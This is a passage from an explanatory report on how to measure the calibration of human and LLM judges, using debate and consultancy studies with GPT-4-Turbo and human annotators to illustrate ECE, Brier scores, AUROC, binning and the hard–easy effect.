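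*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows how much this matters with real confidences. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, and more than half of its stated confidences were exactly 95%. Rejecting 24% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy, but to reach 98% a user had to reject 40%, because there was no threshold in between. The paper also compares five ways of getting a confidence, averaged over four datasets. The share of four sampled answers that agreed ranked first when the points on the curve were joined with straight lines and last when they were joined with steps. Token probabilities, which hardly ever tie, scored the same under both rules. The result of a published comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities may therefore depend on how the evaluators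 joined the points.

### Ranking is separate from calibration

Suppose we replace the model's confidences with 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, in that order. Every group's confidence now equals its accuracy, so ECE falls from 0.179 to zero. The Brier score falls from 0.220 to 0.187, which is what remains without the reliability term. The selective-accuracy curve does not change, because the same 60 verdicts still come first. Of these, 48 are right, so selective accuracy at 60% coverage is still 80%.

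The same holds for any change that keeps the order of the confidences and creates no new ties, since the curve depends only on how the confidences rank the verdicts. Correcting an overconfident judge's probabilities in this way leaves the curve unchanged, even if the judge becomes perfectly calibrated, so a good selective-accuracy curve is not evidence of good calibration. The correction does change which point on the curve a given threshold corresponds to. A threshold of 95% keeps 60 verdicts with the original confidences and none with the corrected ones.

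**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

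Pairing each of the model's 73 right verdicts with each of its 27 wrong ones gives 1,971 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 876 of them, the two tie in 709, and the wrong one is higher in 386. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (876 + 709/2)/1,971, or 0.62. The human's is 0.78. Afrin and Shihab prove that applying a strictly increasing function to the confidences does not change AUROC, and note that a function with flat stretches can change it by creating ties.

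Psychologists drew the same distinction before anyone applied it to language models. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate bias, the general tendency to report high or low confidence, from sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from wrong ones. A calibration curve shows bias as distance from the diagonal and sensitivity as slope. AUROC is meant to measure only sensitivity.

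When most answers share the same confidence score, AUROC depends heavily on the few that don't. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave their highest confidence to between 87% and 97% of answers, and still had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68. Filtering such a model's answers by confidence would do little, whatever its AUROC, because nearly all of them would pass.

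### A forecast of 87 conjectures

A model's forecasts about its own mathematical research are an extreme real example of poor calibration with some apparent skill at ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The same model family then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 entries that had been solved before the forecasts or were faultily stated, leaving 87. Calibration and selective accuracy are measured for these forecasts of success in the same way as for verdicts on someone else's argument.

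| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The mean forecast was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103. The forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but there were only 9. Forecasts were too high on average in all five bands, so ECE equals the mean gap, 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every problem. The reliability term, calculated from the table, is about 0.27, eight times that of the invented model judge.

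AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more included 4 of the 9 that were solved, so their success rate was 24%, compared with 7% for the other 70. Those 17 would have been a good choice for someone with time for only 17 problems, even though their success rate was far below the forecasts.

The evidence for overconfidence here is overwhelming, but the evidence that the model can rank problems is thin. It rests on nine successes, some of them related, since one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues recomputed AUROC on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, keeping related problems together, and got a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.91. The interval includes 0.5, so the data are compatible with no ranking ability. The forecasts also start at 50% by design, so they don't show how the model would rate problems it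 judges it would probably fail.

### How the choice of bins changes the picture

The two invented judges use only four confidences each, so their judgments are easy to group. Token probabilities are nearly all different, so the analyst has to sort them into ranges, or bins, and plot the accuracy of each bin. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the calibration curve of one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three plots look drastically different. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes a review that warns that analysts may "fudge results" through their choice of bins, on purpose or not.

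Wide bins can hide calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. If the judge with 100 verdicts at 60% and 100 at 95% has all of them in one bin, ECE drops from 0.10 to zero. Merging bins can never raise ECE, so using fewer bins can make a judge look better calibrated than it is. Equal-width bins are especially coarse for an overconfident model, because most of its verdicts land in the top bin. Ten equal-width bins between 0 and 100% would group all 80 of the invented model's verdicts at 90% and 99%. Bins with equal numbers of verdicts avoid this, and Afrin and Shihab use them for that part of their audit.

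Narrow bins, by contrast, tend to make ECE too high. Each contains few verdicts, so its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE ignores their sign. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 20 verdicts at 70% confidence, their accuracy will differ from 70% by 8 points on average. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias cannot be removed at a fixed ratio of bins to verdicts and fades only when the number of verdicts grows faster than the number of bins. It cites a suggestion that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of verdicts, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many verdicts.

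Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data, assuming that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. Their procedure, pool-adjacent-violators, starts with each distinct confidence as its own group. It merges any group that is less accurate than the group at the next lower confidence, and repeats this until no such pair remains. In the invented data nothing would merge. If 17 of the model's 20 verdicts at 90% had been right instead of 14, that group would have been more accurate than the group at 99%, and the two would have merged into one group with 65 right out of 80. The main advantage is that two analysts with the same data will get the same curve. The drawback is that if a judge really is less accurate at its highest confidences than at its middling ones, the curve will show only a flat stretch.

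### How many verdicts are enough?

Of the model's 20 verdicts given with 90% confidence, 14 were right. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, puts the underlying accuracy between about 48% and 85%. The interval excludes 90%, which is evidence of overconfidence, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points. Estimating a group's accuracy to within 5 points takes about 250 verdicts in that group if the accuracy is around 80%.

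From 100 verdicts each, the model's overconfidence is beyond doubt, but the evidence that the human is underconfident is only suggestive. The intervals for the human's four groups all include the stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge who gave the human's confidences would get 79 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The human got 86, which is 1.8 standard deviations higher, and luck would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, a little under one time in ten. The human's ECE of 0.07 is even weaker evidence, because the calibrated judge would average about 0.06 through luck alone. A perfectly calibrated judge who gave the model's confidences would get 91 right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The model got 73, which is seven standard deviations lower.

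To show this comparison with a calibrated judge on the plot, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes many times as if the stated probabilities were correct, redraw the curve each time, and shade the region around the diagonal where most of the redrawn curves fall. Only the parts of the real curve outside the shading are evidence of miscalibration.

The selective-accuracy curve is noisiest at low coverage, where few verdicts remain. The human's 97% at 30% coverage comes from 29 right out of 30, with an interval from 83% to 99%. The curve's points share verdicts, so they move together and the curve tends to look smoother than is warranted. If two more of the 30 most confident verdicts had been wrong, accuracy would have dropped to 90% at 30% coverage and to 92% at 60%. The model's modest improvement is also uncertain. It was right in 80% of its 60 most confident verdicts and 62.5% of the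 other 40, a difference of 1.9 standard errors.

All of these intervals assume that one verdict's error carries no information about another's. That fails when several verdicts concern the same question, as when five people read debates about one story. If the passage that settles the question is easy to misread, all five may go wrong together. A standard approximation for the effective number of verdicts is

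effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of verdicts, m the number per question, and ρ the correlation between the errors of two verdicts on the same question. A hundred verdicts on 20 questions, five each, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 33 independent ones, and the interval is about 1.7 times as wide.

The remedy is to compute the interval by resampling whole questions, not single verdicts, as Khaitan and colleagues did with their groups of related conjectures. Afrin and Shihab have a similar problem on a larger scale. For each of the 448 rows in their main analysis, they corrected a judge's probabilities on one kind of task and tested them on another, but the rows reuse the same eight judges and eight kinds of task. They therefore resample judges and tasks, and warn that the evidence is weaker than the number of rows suggests.

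### Comparing judges of unequal accuracy

The human's selective-accuracy curve lies above the model's at every coverage, but it starts 13 points higher, so part of its lead does not come from confidence. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that a more accurate system can have a better curve of this kind even if its confidence is no better at picking out its mistakes.

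One rough correction for accuracy is to compare the proportional fall in each judge's error rate. At 60% coverage the model's error rate falls by about a quarter, from 27% to 20%, while the human's falls by almost two-thirds, from 14% to 5%, so the human's confidences are still more useful in this example. A more formal correction subtracts the best curve that a judge of the same accuracy could have achieved, but Traub and colleagues point out that the result still depends on accuracy.

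AUROC only partly avoids the problem. It compares right verdicts with wrong ones and ignores how many there are of each, so a judge that is right 60% of the time and ranks its verdicts well can have a higher AUROC than one that is right 95% of the time, although few users would prefer the first judge. AUROC also depends partly on how hard the questions are. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses on every trial and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by luck. A person can have a high AUROC on easy questions and a low one on hard questions. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on large sets of human data, and found that many depended strongly on task performance and none had every desirable property.

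AUROC is also hard to compare between very accurate judges because they make so few mistakes. In the medical study, GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.79 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had 0.87. On 108 questions, they made only four and six errors respectively (96.3% and 94.4% accuracy), so a single different answer could change their AUROC order. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined.

Differences in accuracy also distort calibration measures, because confidence levels that fit easy questions can be far too high for hard ones. Radharapu and colleagues found this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained as a judge. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.007 on RewardBench, where judges' accuracy is high, and 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. They attribute the good results on RewardBench to that high accuracy, which made overconfidence look like good calibration.

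## What happened when people and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts?

People were right more often than GPT-4-Turbo, which matters for any comparison of their confidence. Khan and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

GPT-4-Turbo did about as well as guessing (50%) when it saw only the question and the two answers, and a consultant barely improved its accuracy. It got 92.5% right when it could read the whole story, so the questions were not too hard for it. The 60% for people is only a rough baseline because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions, while the main test had 47.

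The model's accuracies and confidences also come from different prompts. The accuracy prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason about the arguments before giving a verdict, which the confidence prompt did not allow. Subtracting 76% from the model's average confidence therefore would not measure its overconfidence under either prompt.

### How the human trial worked

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral. In the first week, each person judged 24 easy practice questions, six under each of the four protocols, and saw the right answer after every verdict. The practice questions were about magazine articles, so they didn't reveal the answers to any of the hard science-fiction questions. In the second week, each person judged 24 hard questions without being shown the right answers.

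The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as poor. That left 21 people. They wanted a procedure that would work without an answer key, so they did not select on accuracy, but they later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave a similar order.

The main test ran for four weeks, after seven smaller experiments over five weeks. Each of the 21 judges received the 47 questions, each about a different story, and saw each question under only one of the four protocols. The assignments rotated, so every question appeared under all four. The researchers collected 953 of a possible 987 verdicts, or about 238 per protocol and about five per question under each protocol. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and they produced a new transcript for every judge, so judges with the same question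 and protocol read different arguments.

People chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's explanation in each case. In 67% of the failed debates, the expert defending the right answer chose poor quotations. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

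When no contrary evidence appears, a judge has more reason to be confident in a debate than with a single consultant. A judge who asks a consultant for contrary evidence and gets none cannot tell whether there is none or the consultant is withholding it. In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and has an incentive to quote any line that damages the other side's case. If the opponent quotes no such line, that is some evidence that none exists, although the failed debates show that opponents often missed one.

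### People were underconfident in debate

In static debate, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Of about 238 verdicts, a user who accepted only these would have kept roughly 155, with about 9 errors, and referred the other third of the questions elsewhere. Accepting every verdict would have meant about 29 errors, so the threshold would have avoided about two-thirds of them.

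The same figures also show that people were underconfident, without any need to read values off the calibration plot. If 88% of all verdicts were right and 94% of those kept were right, then about 77% of those dropped were right:

(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 ≈ 0.77

Judges entered confidence in steps of 5 points, so the dropped verdicts had confidences between 55% and 70%. Even if all of them had been at 70%, people would have been underconfident by 7 points in this group. The actual gap was probably larger, since some of these verdicts must have been at 55% or 60%.

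By a similar calculation, average confidence across static debate as a whole was at most 86%, which is below the accuracy of 88%. Even reaching 86% would require every kept verdict to be at 95% and every dropped one at 70%. The calibration plot shows the same pattern, and Khan and colleagues describe people as underconfident in both static and interactive debate. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, says more cautiously that the human judges were reasonably calibrated and "at least they're not overconfident".

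People's confidence was useful in consultancy too, but less so. At every threshold, their selective accuracy was higher in debate.

### GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in all four protocols

GPT-4-Turbo's calibration curves showed overconfidence on the transcripts from all four protocols. Khan and colleagues plot the curves but give no average gap or ECE in the text, so the size of the overconfidence is hard to state. They describe it as especially strong in consultancy. It was smaller in interactive debate, where the model could read the human judge's messages.

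The model's selective accuracy was also higher in debate than in consultancy at every coverage level. But even its most confident verdicts were fairly inaccurate, especially in consultancy, so setting a very high confidence threshold would not have made this judge reliable.

Khan and colleagues attribute the low selective accuracy to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone cannot explain it, because selective accuracy depends only on how confidence ranks the verdicts. Many of the verdicts the model was most confident in must have been wrong, so it had a ranking problem as well as a calibration problem.

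The likely reason in consultancy is that the model believed the consultant too readily. Michael says that the judge in this study sided with the consultant roughly 90% of the time. If the consultant defended the right answer in half the cases, that rate and the judge's 54% accuracy would mean that the judge sided with the consultant about 94% of the time when the consultant was right and 86% of the time when the consultant was wrong. It would then have been correct in only 14% of the cases where the consultant defended the wrong answer. These percentages are rough because Michael's figure is a spoken approximation. If a judge accepts nearly everything it hears, its confidence mostly reflects how persuasive the consultant is, so a persuasive consultant gets the same high confidence whether the answer is right or wrong.

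### Reversing the order of the answers

Khan and colleagues report that in "25% of the total cases", GPT-4-Turbo stayed over 98% confident even though swapping answers A and B reversed its verdict.

It is unclear what the 25% is a share of. "Total cases" could mean everything the model judged, or only the cases in which it reversed its verdict. Khan and colleagues used the same words in the first version of the paper, and the accuracy figures don't settle the question. A reversed pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so a judge could reverse itself on a quarter of all debates and still be right 76% of the time.

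The sentence probably gives a share of the reversed cases, though the text does not prove it. It comes directly after a prediction that confidence would be near 50% in those cases, and it reports the exceptions. The caption of the accompanying plot says only that "some cases" still had high confidence.

On either reading, this is unusually clear evidence of overconfidence because it doesn't require an answer key. If a judge picks one answer and then the other, each with 98% confidence, exactly one verdict is wrong, so its accuracy over the pair is 50% and it is overconfident by 48 points.

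How much these cases contribute to the model's overall overconfidence depends on whether they were a quarter of everything it judged or a quarter of the reversals. If they were a quarter of everything, they would add 12 points to its average gap between confidence and accuracy. If they were a quarter of the reversals, and the model reversed itself on, say, 20% of transcripts, they would add only 2.4 points. Most of the overconfidence would then have to come from wrong verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, which swapping the answers would not reveal.

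### Pooling people's verdicts

Several people had judged each question under each protocol, so Khan and colleagues could test whether combining their verdicts improved accuracy. They tried using the most confident verdict, a simple majority, and a majority weighted by confidence or by confidence squared. All four methods raised accuracy in every protocol, and the weighted majorities worked best. In debate they raised it from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

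A confidence-weighted majority adds up the probabilities that the judges give to each answer. Suppose two judges give A probabilities of 55% and 60%, and a third gives B 95%. A simple majority picks A. The weighted total is 55 + 60 + 5 = 120 for A and 45 + 40 + 95 = 180 for B, so B wins because the third judge was much more confident than the other two.

The method works even if the judges are underconfident. If they all move their probabilities toward 50% by the same proportion, the same answer still comes out ahead. But the method needs people to be more confident in verdicts that are more likely to be right, and the results from the 75% threshold suggest they were.

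Pooling would have left accuracy at 88% if the same questions had fooled every judge. With completely independent errors, a simple majority of three judges with 88% accuracy would be right 96% of the time, and a majority of five almost 99%. The observed 95–98% is close to that, so most mistakes seem to have been particular to one judge or one transcript. Khan and colleagues could not separate the two, because every judge had read a different transcript. Pooling might mainly correct for inattentive judges or for debates in which the expert with the right answer argued badly.

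The 98% accuracy figure warrants some caution. It amounts to a single error on 47 questions, and the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions. The researchers also compared several methods on the same questions and reported the best, which tends to overstate that method's accuracy. The procedure also takes a lot of work, since reaching 98% required six votes, and therefore six debates and six people, for each question.

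Repeated votes helped the model less than they helped people. In debate, taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts, generated with reasoning and some randomness, raised accuracy by 4 points. In consultancy, more votes lowered accuracy by up to half a point. The comparison with people is not quite fair, since the model reread the same transcript each time while the human verdicts came from different transcripts. But voting can only remove errors that vary from one reading to the next, so it cannot correct a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer.

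### How well does the comparison hold up?

People had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy, and Khan and colleagues conclude from this that they were better calibrated in debate. But people were also right more often in debate, which by itself lowers the Brier score. A judge who always reported their average accuracy as their confidence would be perfectly calibrated in both settings, yet would score 0.106 in debate (0.88 × 0.12) and 0.172 in consultancy (0.78 × 0.22).

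People's average confidence might even have been further from their accuracy in debate than in consultancy. The researchers note that judges were only slightly more confident in debates, although they were 10 points more accurate. Suppose their average confidence was 80% in debate and 78% in consultancy. They would then be underconfident by 8 points in debate and have no average gap in consultancy, though they could still be badly calibrated in consultancy if, for instance, they trusted wrong consultants too much and right ones too little. So the lower Brier scores show that people's probabilities were better forecasts in debate, but not that they were better calibrated. The finding that people were underconfident in debate does not depend on the Brier scores.

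People could not enter a confidence above 95%. This limit cannot explain their low confidence in the dropped verdicts, which they gave 70% or less and still got right about 77% of the time. The limit matters more for the calculation over all static debates. If people could have entered 100%, their highest possible average confidence would have been 89.5%, slightly above their accuracy, and the calculation would no longer show that they were underconfident on average.

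Applying the same limit to GPT-4-Turbo would shrink the gap in the confidently reversed cases from at least 48 points to 45, so the limit does not explain the difference between people and the model.

The 953 verdicts came from only 47 questions, too few to clearly distinguish the model's 54% in consultancy from guessing. The human results have better support because Khan and colleagues combined the main test with the seven earlier experiments, which used different questions, for a total of 3,315 verdicts on 191 questions. The plots looked much the same, and accuracy in static debate was between 86% and 92% in every experiment. Since the experts, prompts and word limits varied, the human result does not seem to be a chance result of one experiment. But it covers only one kind of task, short stories with quotations that the judge can trust.

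Unlike typical annotators, the people in this study had passed a filter that favoured accurate judges and had practised giving calibrated probabilities. Each had also seen the outcomes of twelve consultancies during training, so they had a chance to learn that consultants are often wrong. GPT-4-Turbo got no examples or feedback, only a prompt saying that the consultant might be arguing for either answer.

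The filter probably made people look more underconfident than an unselected group would, because it raised accuracy without necessarily raising confidence. So the study cannot show that people in general are better calibrated than GPT-4-Turbo. But people made fewer mistakes than the model on the same transcripts, which means the transcripts contained enough evidence for a trained reader to do well. Misleading transcripts therefore can't fully explain the model's high confidence in wrong answers.

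GPT-4-Turbo also had a disadvantage that people did not, because it had picked the most persuasive of each expert's sixteen drafts, using the same prompt later used to measure its confidence. Khan and colleagues had in effect searched for arguments that would make GPT-4-Turbo confident.

In debate, both sides' arguments are selected this way, so the effects partly cancel. In consultancy, every argument is selected to push the judge toward the consultant's answer, which could explain part of the stronger overconfidence there. The researchers found that selecting from more drafts made GPT-4-Turbo less accurate in consultancy, because it helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

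The selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the same kind of questions and found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before the consultant was trained to persuade. That is well above the 50% one would want, but below the roughly 90% that Michael gives for Khan and colleagues' judge. The lower rate is what one would expect if selection made the problem worse, although the two studies also used different models as experts. The model's overconfidence in Khan and colleagues' study is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident it would be with arguments that nobody had optimised against it.

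GPT-4-Turbo's confidences all came from token probabilities under a single prompt, so its overconfidence might have been an artifact of that method. But when Arnesen and colleagues asked it to write out its probabilities instead, those were overconfident too. They needed a calibrated judge to provide rewards for training debaters, so they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts, including those Khan and colleagues had collected. This improved both its accuracy and its calibration on debates and consultancies.

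We can't tell from this study whether this result extends to other models, because Khan and colleagues drew calibration curves only for GPT-4-Turbo. For other judges, including Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, they compared only accuracy. They also considered GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and expected it to be better calibrated. But it always chose answer A, which made it useless as a judge.

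In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate still had an advantage over consultancy with some newer judge models (Claude, Gemini and Qwen) on code, logic and mathematics, provided the judge was above a certain level of capability.

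## How well calibrated are human judges?

The 21 annotators who read the same transcripts as GPT-4-Turbo were underconfident. They had passed a filter and practised on a calibration game. In two other studies of debate and consultancy, people were overconfident, at least in the verdicts they were most sure of.

### Judges who were also debaters

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in 2023 from 19 people who served as both experts and judges. Twelve were on New York University's debate team and six were researchers on the project. In some sessions GPT-4 took the place of the human experts. The judge decided when to end each session and learned the right answer afterward.

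| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE of final verdicts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Some of this ECE is due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.06 in human debate and 0.07 or 0.08 in the other settings, if the confidences were spread evenly over the five bins from 50% to 100%. So the three settings at 0.16 and 0.17 are indistinguishable, and human debate was probably better by an uncertain amount. Practice doesn't explain human debate's advantage, because the researchers introduced consultancy only in June, after four months of debates.

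The calibration curves show that judges in all four settings were overconfident when they gave 90–100%. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy. The curves include the probabilities judges entered during a session as well as their final ones, because the final ones alone would have left too few in each bin. The curves therefore partly reflect judges who were still making up their minds. With all these probabilities included, AI debate had the lowest ECE, apparently because its judges often stayed between 50% and 60%, where their confidence was closer to their accuracy.

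Judges were also overconfident at the top of the scale in their final verdicts in human debate. Verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, a gap of at least 7 points. Keeping only these verdicts would have cut the error rate from 16% to 12%. In the 2024 study, a lower confidence threshold of 75% halved the error rate, from 12% to 6%.

Flaws in the answer key account for part of the 7 points. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They called it ambiguous in 10% of cases and wrong or probably wrong in another 3%, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time. The judges knew they had to predict the official answer, so a well-calibrated judge should have allowed for bad questions and rarely gone above 95%. But a judge who gave 97% because the story clearly supported an answer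 made a smaller mistake than one who believed a false argument.

Confident mistakes lowered the judges' scores. Before the penalty for extra rounds, the average was about −0.8 in human debate and −1.05 in human consultancy. A judge who entered 50% every time would have scored −1. The consultancy judges did no better than this, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. If they had given their chosen answer 74% every time, they would have averaged −0.83.

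Stopping too early may have added to the overconfidence. In a quarter of the human debates where the judge was wrong, the judge had decided after a single round, before either expert could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once. Judges who stop when they feel sure will sometimes stop when they are overconfident, and another round might have corrected that. Khan and colleagues' debates always ran for three rounds, so their judges could not stop early.

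### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had strong views on their subject, COVID-19, which people are unlikely to have about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and chose 68. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

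Each judge called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. After three rounds with one or two GPT-4o experts, the judge answered again. The experts could cite web pages, including unreliable ones. There were 448 sessions of each protocol.

Judges were overconfident in both protocols, most of all above 80%. The Brier scores moved in opposite directions:

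| Stage | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Giving 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25, so the judges' probabilities were worse than a constant 50% before they heard any arguments. Debate made them slightly better than that baseline, and consultancy made them much worse.

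The last column, the uncertainty term of Murphy's decomposition, allows for the differences in accuracy. Resolution cannot be negative, so any excess over that column must come from miscalibration. After consultancy the excess is 0.095, so the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 31 points, the square root of the excess. The minimum gap was 15 points after debate, compared with 20 before. Just over half of debate's improvement in the Brier score comes from higher accuracy. Consultancy hardly changed accuracy, so nearly all of its harm to the Brier score came from changes in the judges' confidence.

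These calculations treat a rating from 0 to 100 as a probability, which is questionable when there are only two possible answers. The rates at which judges who began with ratings of 40 or less later changed their answers imply that about half of them had been right at the start, so many probably meant "I'm guessing" by a low number. But fewer than one session in five began with such a rating under either protocol. Judges who began at 70 or more were right only about 69% of the time. They look overconfident if ratings are probabilities, and more so if 0 meant a guess, because a rating of 70 would then stand for 85%.

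In consultancy, the judges' main weakness was that they believed the consultant. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy for each combination of consultant and initial opinion, and their figures imply that judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong. In the story study, human consultants with the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% still had it at the end.

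Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63% to 56% in consultancy, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59% to 64%. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, compared with 10 points after a debate.

The comparison between the protocols is imperfect because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 people did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges started from almost the same accuracy and Brier score as the consultancy judges, which is somewhat reassuring, but careful people may still gain more from hearing two sides.

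In one version of the paper, only model judges assess climate claims. But according to the abstract published at NeurIPS 2025, debate beat consultancy by 4–10% among human judges across COVID-19 and climate claims, and improved their calibration. The abstract gives no separate calibration figures for climate, so the evidence of human overconfidence here comes only from COVID-19 claims.

### Which differences could explain the results?

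The studies differ in so many ways that no single cause can be isolated, but some explanations fit better than others.

| | Khan and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 21 of 30 hired annotators, filtered for agreement and good explanations | 19 people, mostly student debaters and researchers | 68 online participants, chosen for their beliefs and careful answers |
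| Feedback | During practice only | After every session | None described |
| Incentive for honest confidence | Instructions and a calibration game | Ranking by a proper score | None described |
| Belief before the arguments | Almost none | Almost none | Mainstream or sceptical |
| Difficulty (accuracy in debate, consultancy) | 88%, 78% | 84%, 74% with human experts | 70%, 60% |
| Confidence scale | 55–95%, in steps of 5 | A probability for each answer | A rating from 0 to 100 |
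| Calibration in debate | Underconfident | With human experts, overconfident above 90% and underconfident below | Overconfident, especially above 80% |

Feedback and incentives cannot explain why the two story studies disagree. The judges who saw the right answer after every session and competed on a proper scoring rule were overconfident at the top of the scale, while those who had neither feedback nor incentives during the test were underconfident. Feedback or incentives could still have helped the COVID-19 judges, who apparently had no way to find out that their confident verdicts were often wrong.

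The 95% limit on Khan and colleagues' confidence scale explains a little of the difference in calibration between the two studies. But if Michael and colleagues had imposed the same limit, their judges would still have been overconfident, with 95% confidence in debate verdicts that were right 88% of the time. Clearer questions probably matter more, since Khan and colleagues discarded any that a reader had called ambiguous.

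Prior belief may well explain the COVID-19 result, because those judges were overconfident before the session began and debate only partly reduced their overconfidence. In the 2024 study, filtering the judges probably shifted the results toward underconfidence.

The most accurate judges were underconfident and the least accurate were overconfident, which also fits an effect of difficulty that psychologists knew about long before these experiments.

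### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) studied this **hard–easy effect** in *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* In one of their tasks, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right little more than half the time, but their average confidence was around two-thirds.

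The usual explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose someone's average confidence is 75% on a set of questions where they are right 60% of the time, and 82% on a set where they are right 90% of the time. They noticed that the second set was easier, but not how much easier, so they are overconfident by 15 points on the first set and underconfident by 8 on the second. It would be wrong to call this person overconfident or underconfident in general.

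Part of the effect is arithmetic. Confidence on two-answer questions can only range from 50% to 100%, so someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident, and someone who is always right can't be overconfident. The judges' accuracy in these studies therefore limits how over- or underconfident they could have been, and a fair comparison between two groups of people would need questions that both find equally hard.

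### Random error can look like bias

In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that adding random error to otherwise accurate judgments can produce both apparent overconfidence and apparent underconfidence in the same data, depending on how the analyst groups the data.

Suppose a judge gives 800 verdicts, in four groups of 200 whose real chances of being right are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The judge enters exactly the right number half the time. In a quarter of cases the number is 10 points too low, and in a quarter it is 10 points too high. There is no bias in either direction, yet the calibration curve looks like this:

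| Confidence entered | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | 150 | 95 | 63% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 90% | 150 | 130 | 87% |
| 100% | 50 | 45 | 90% |

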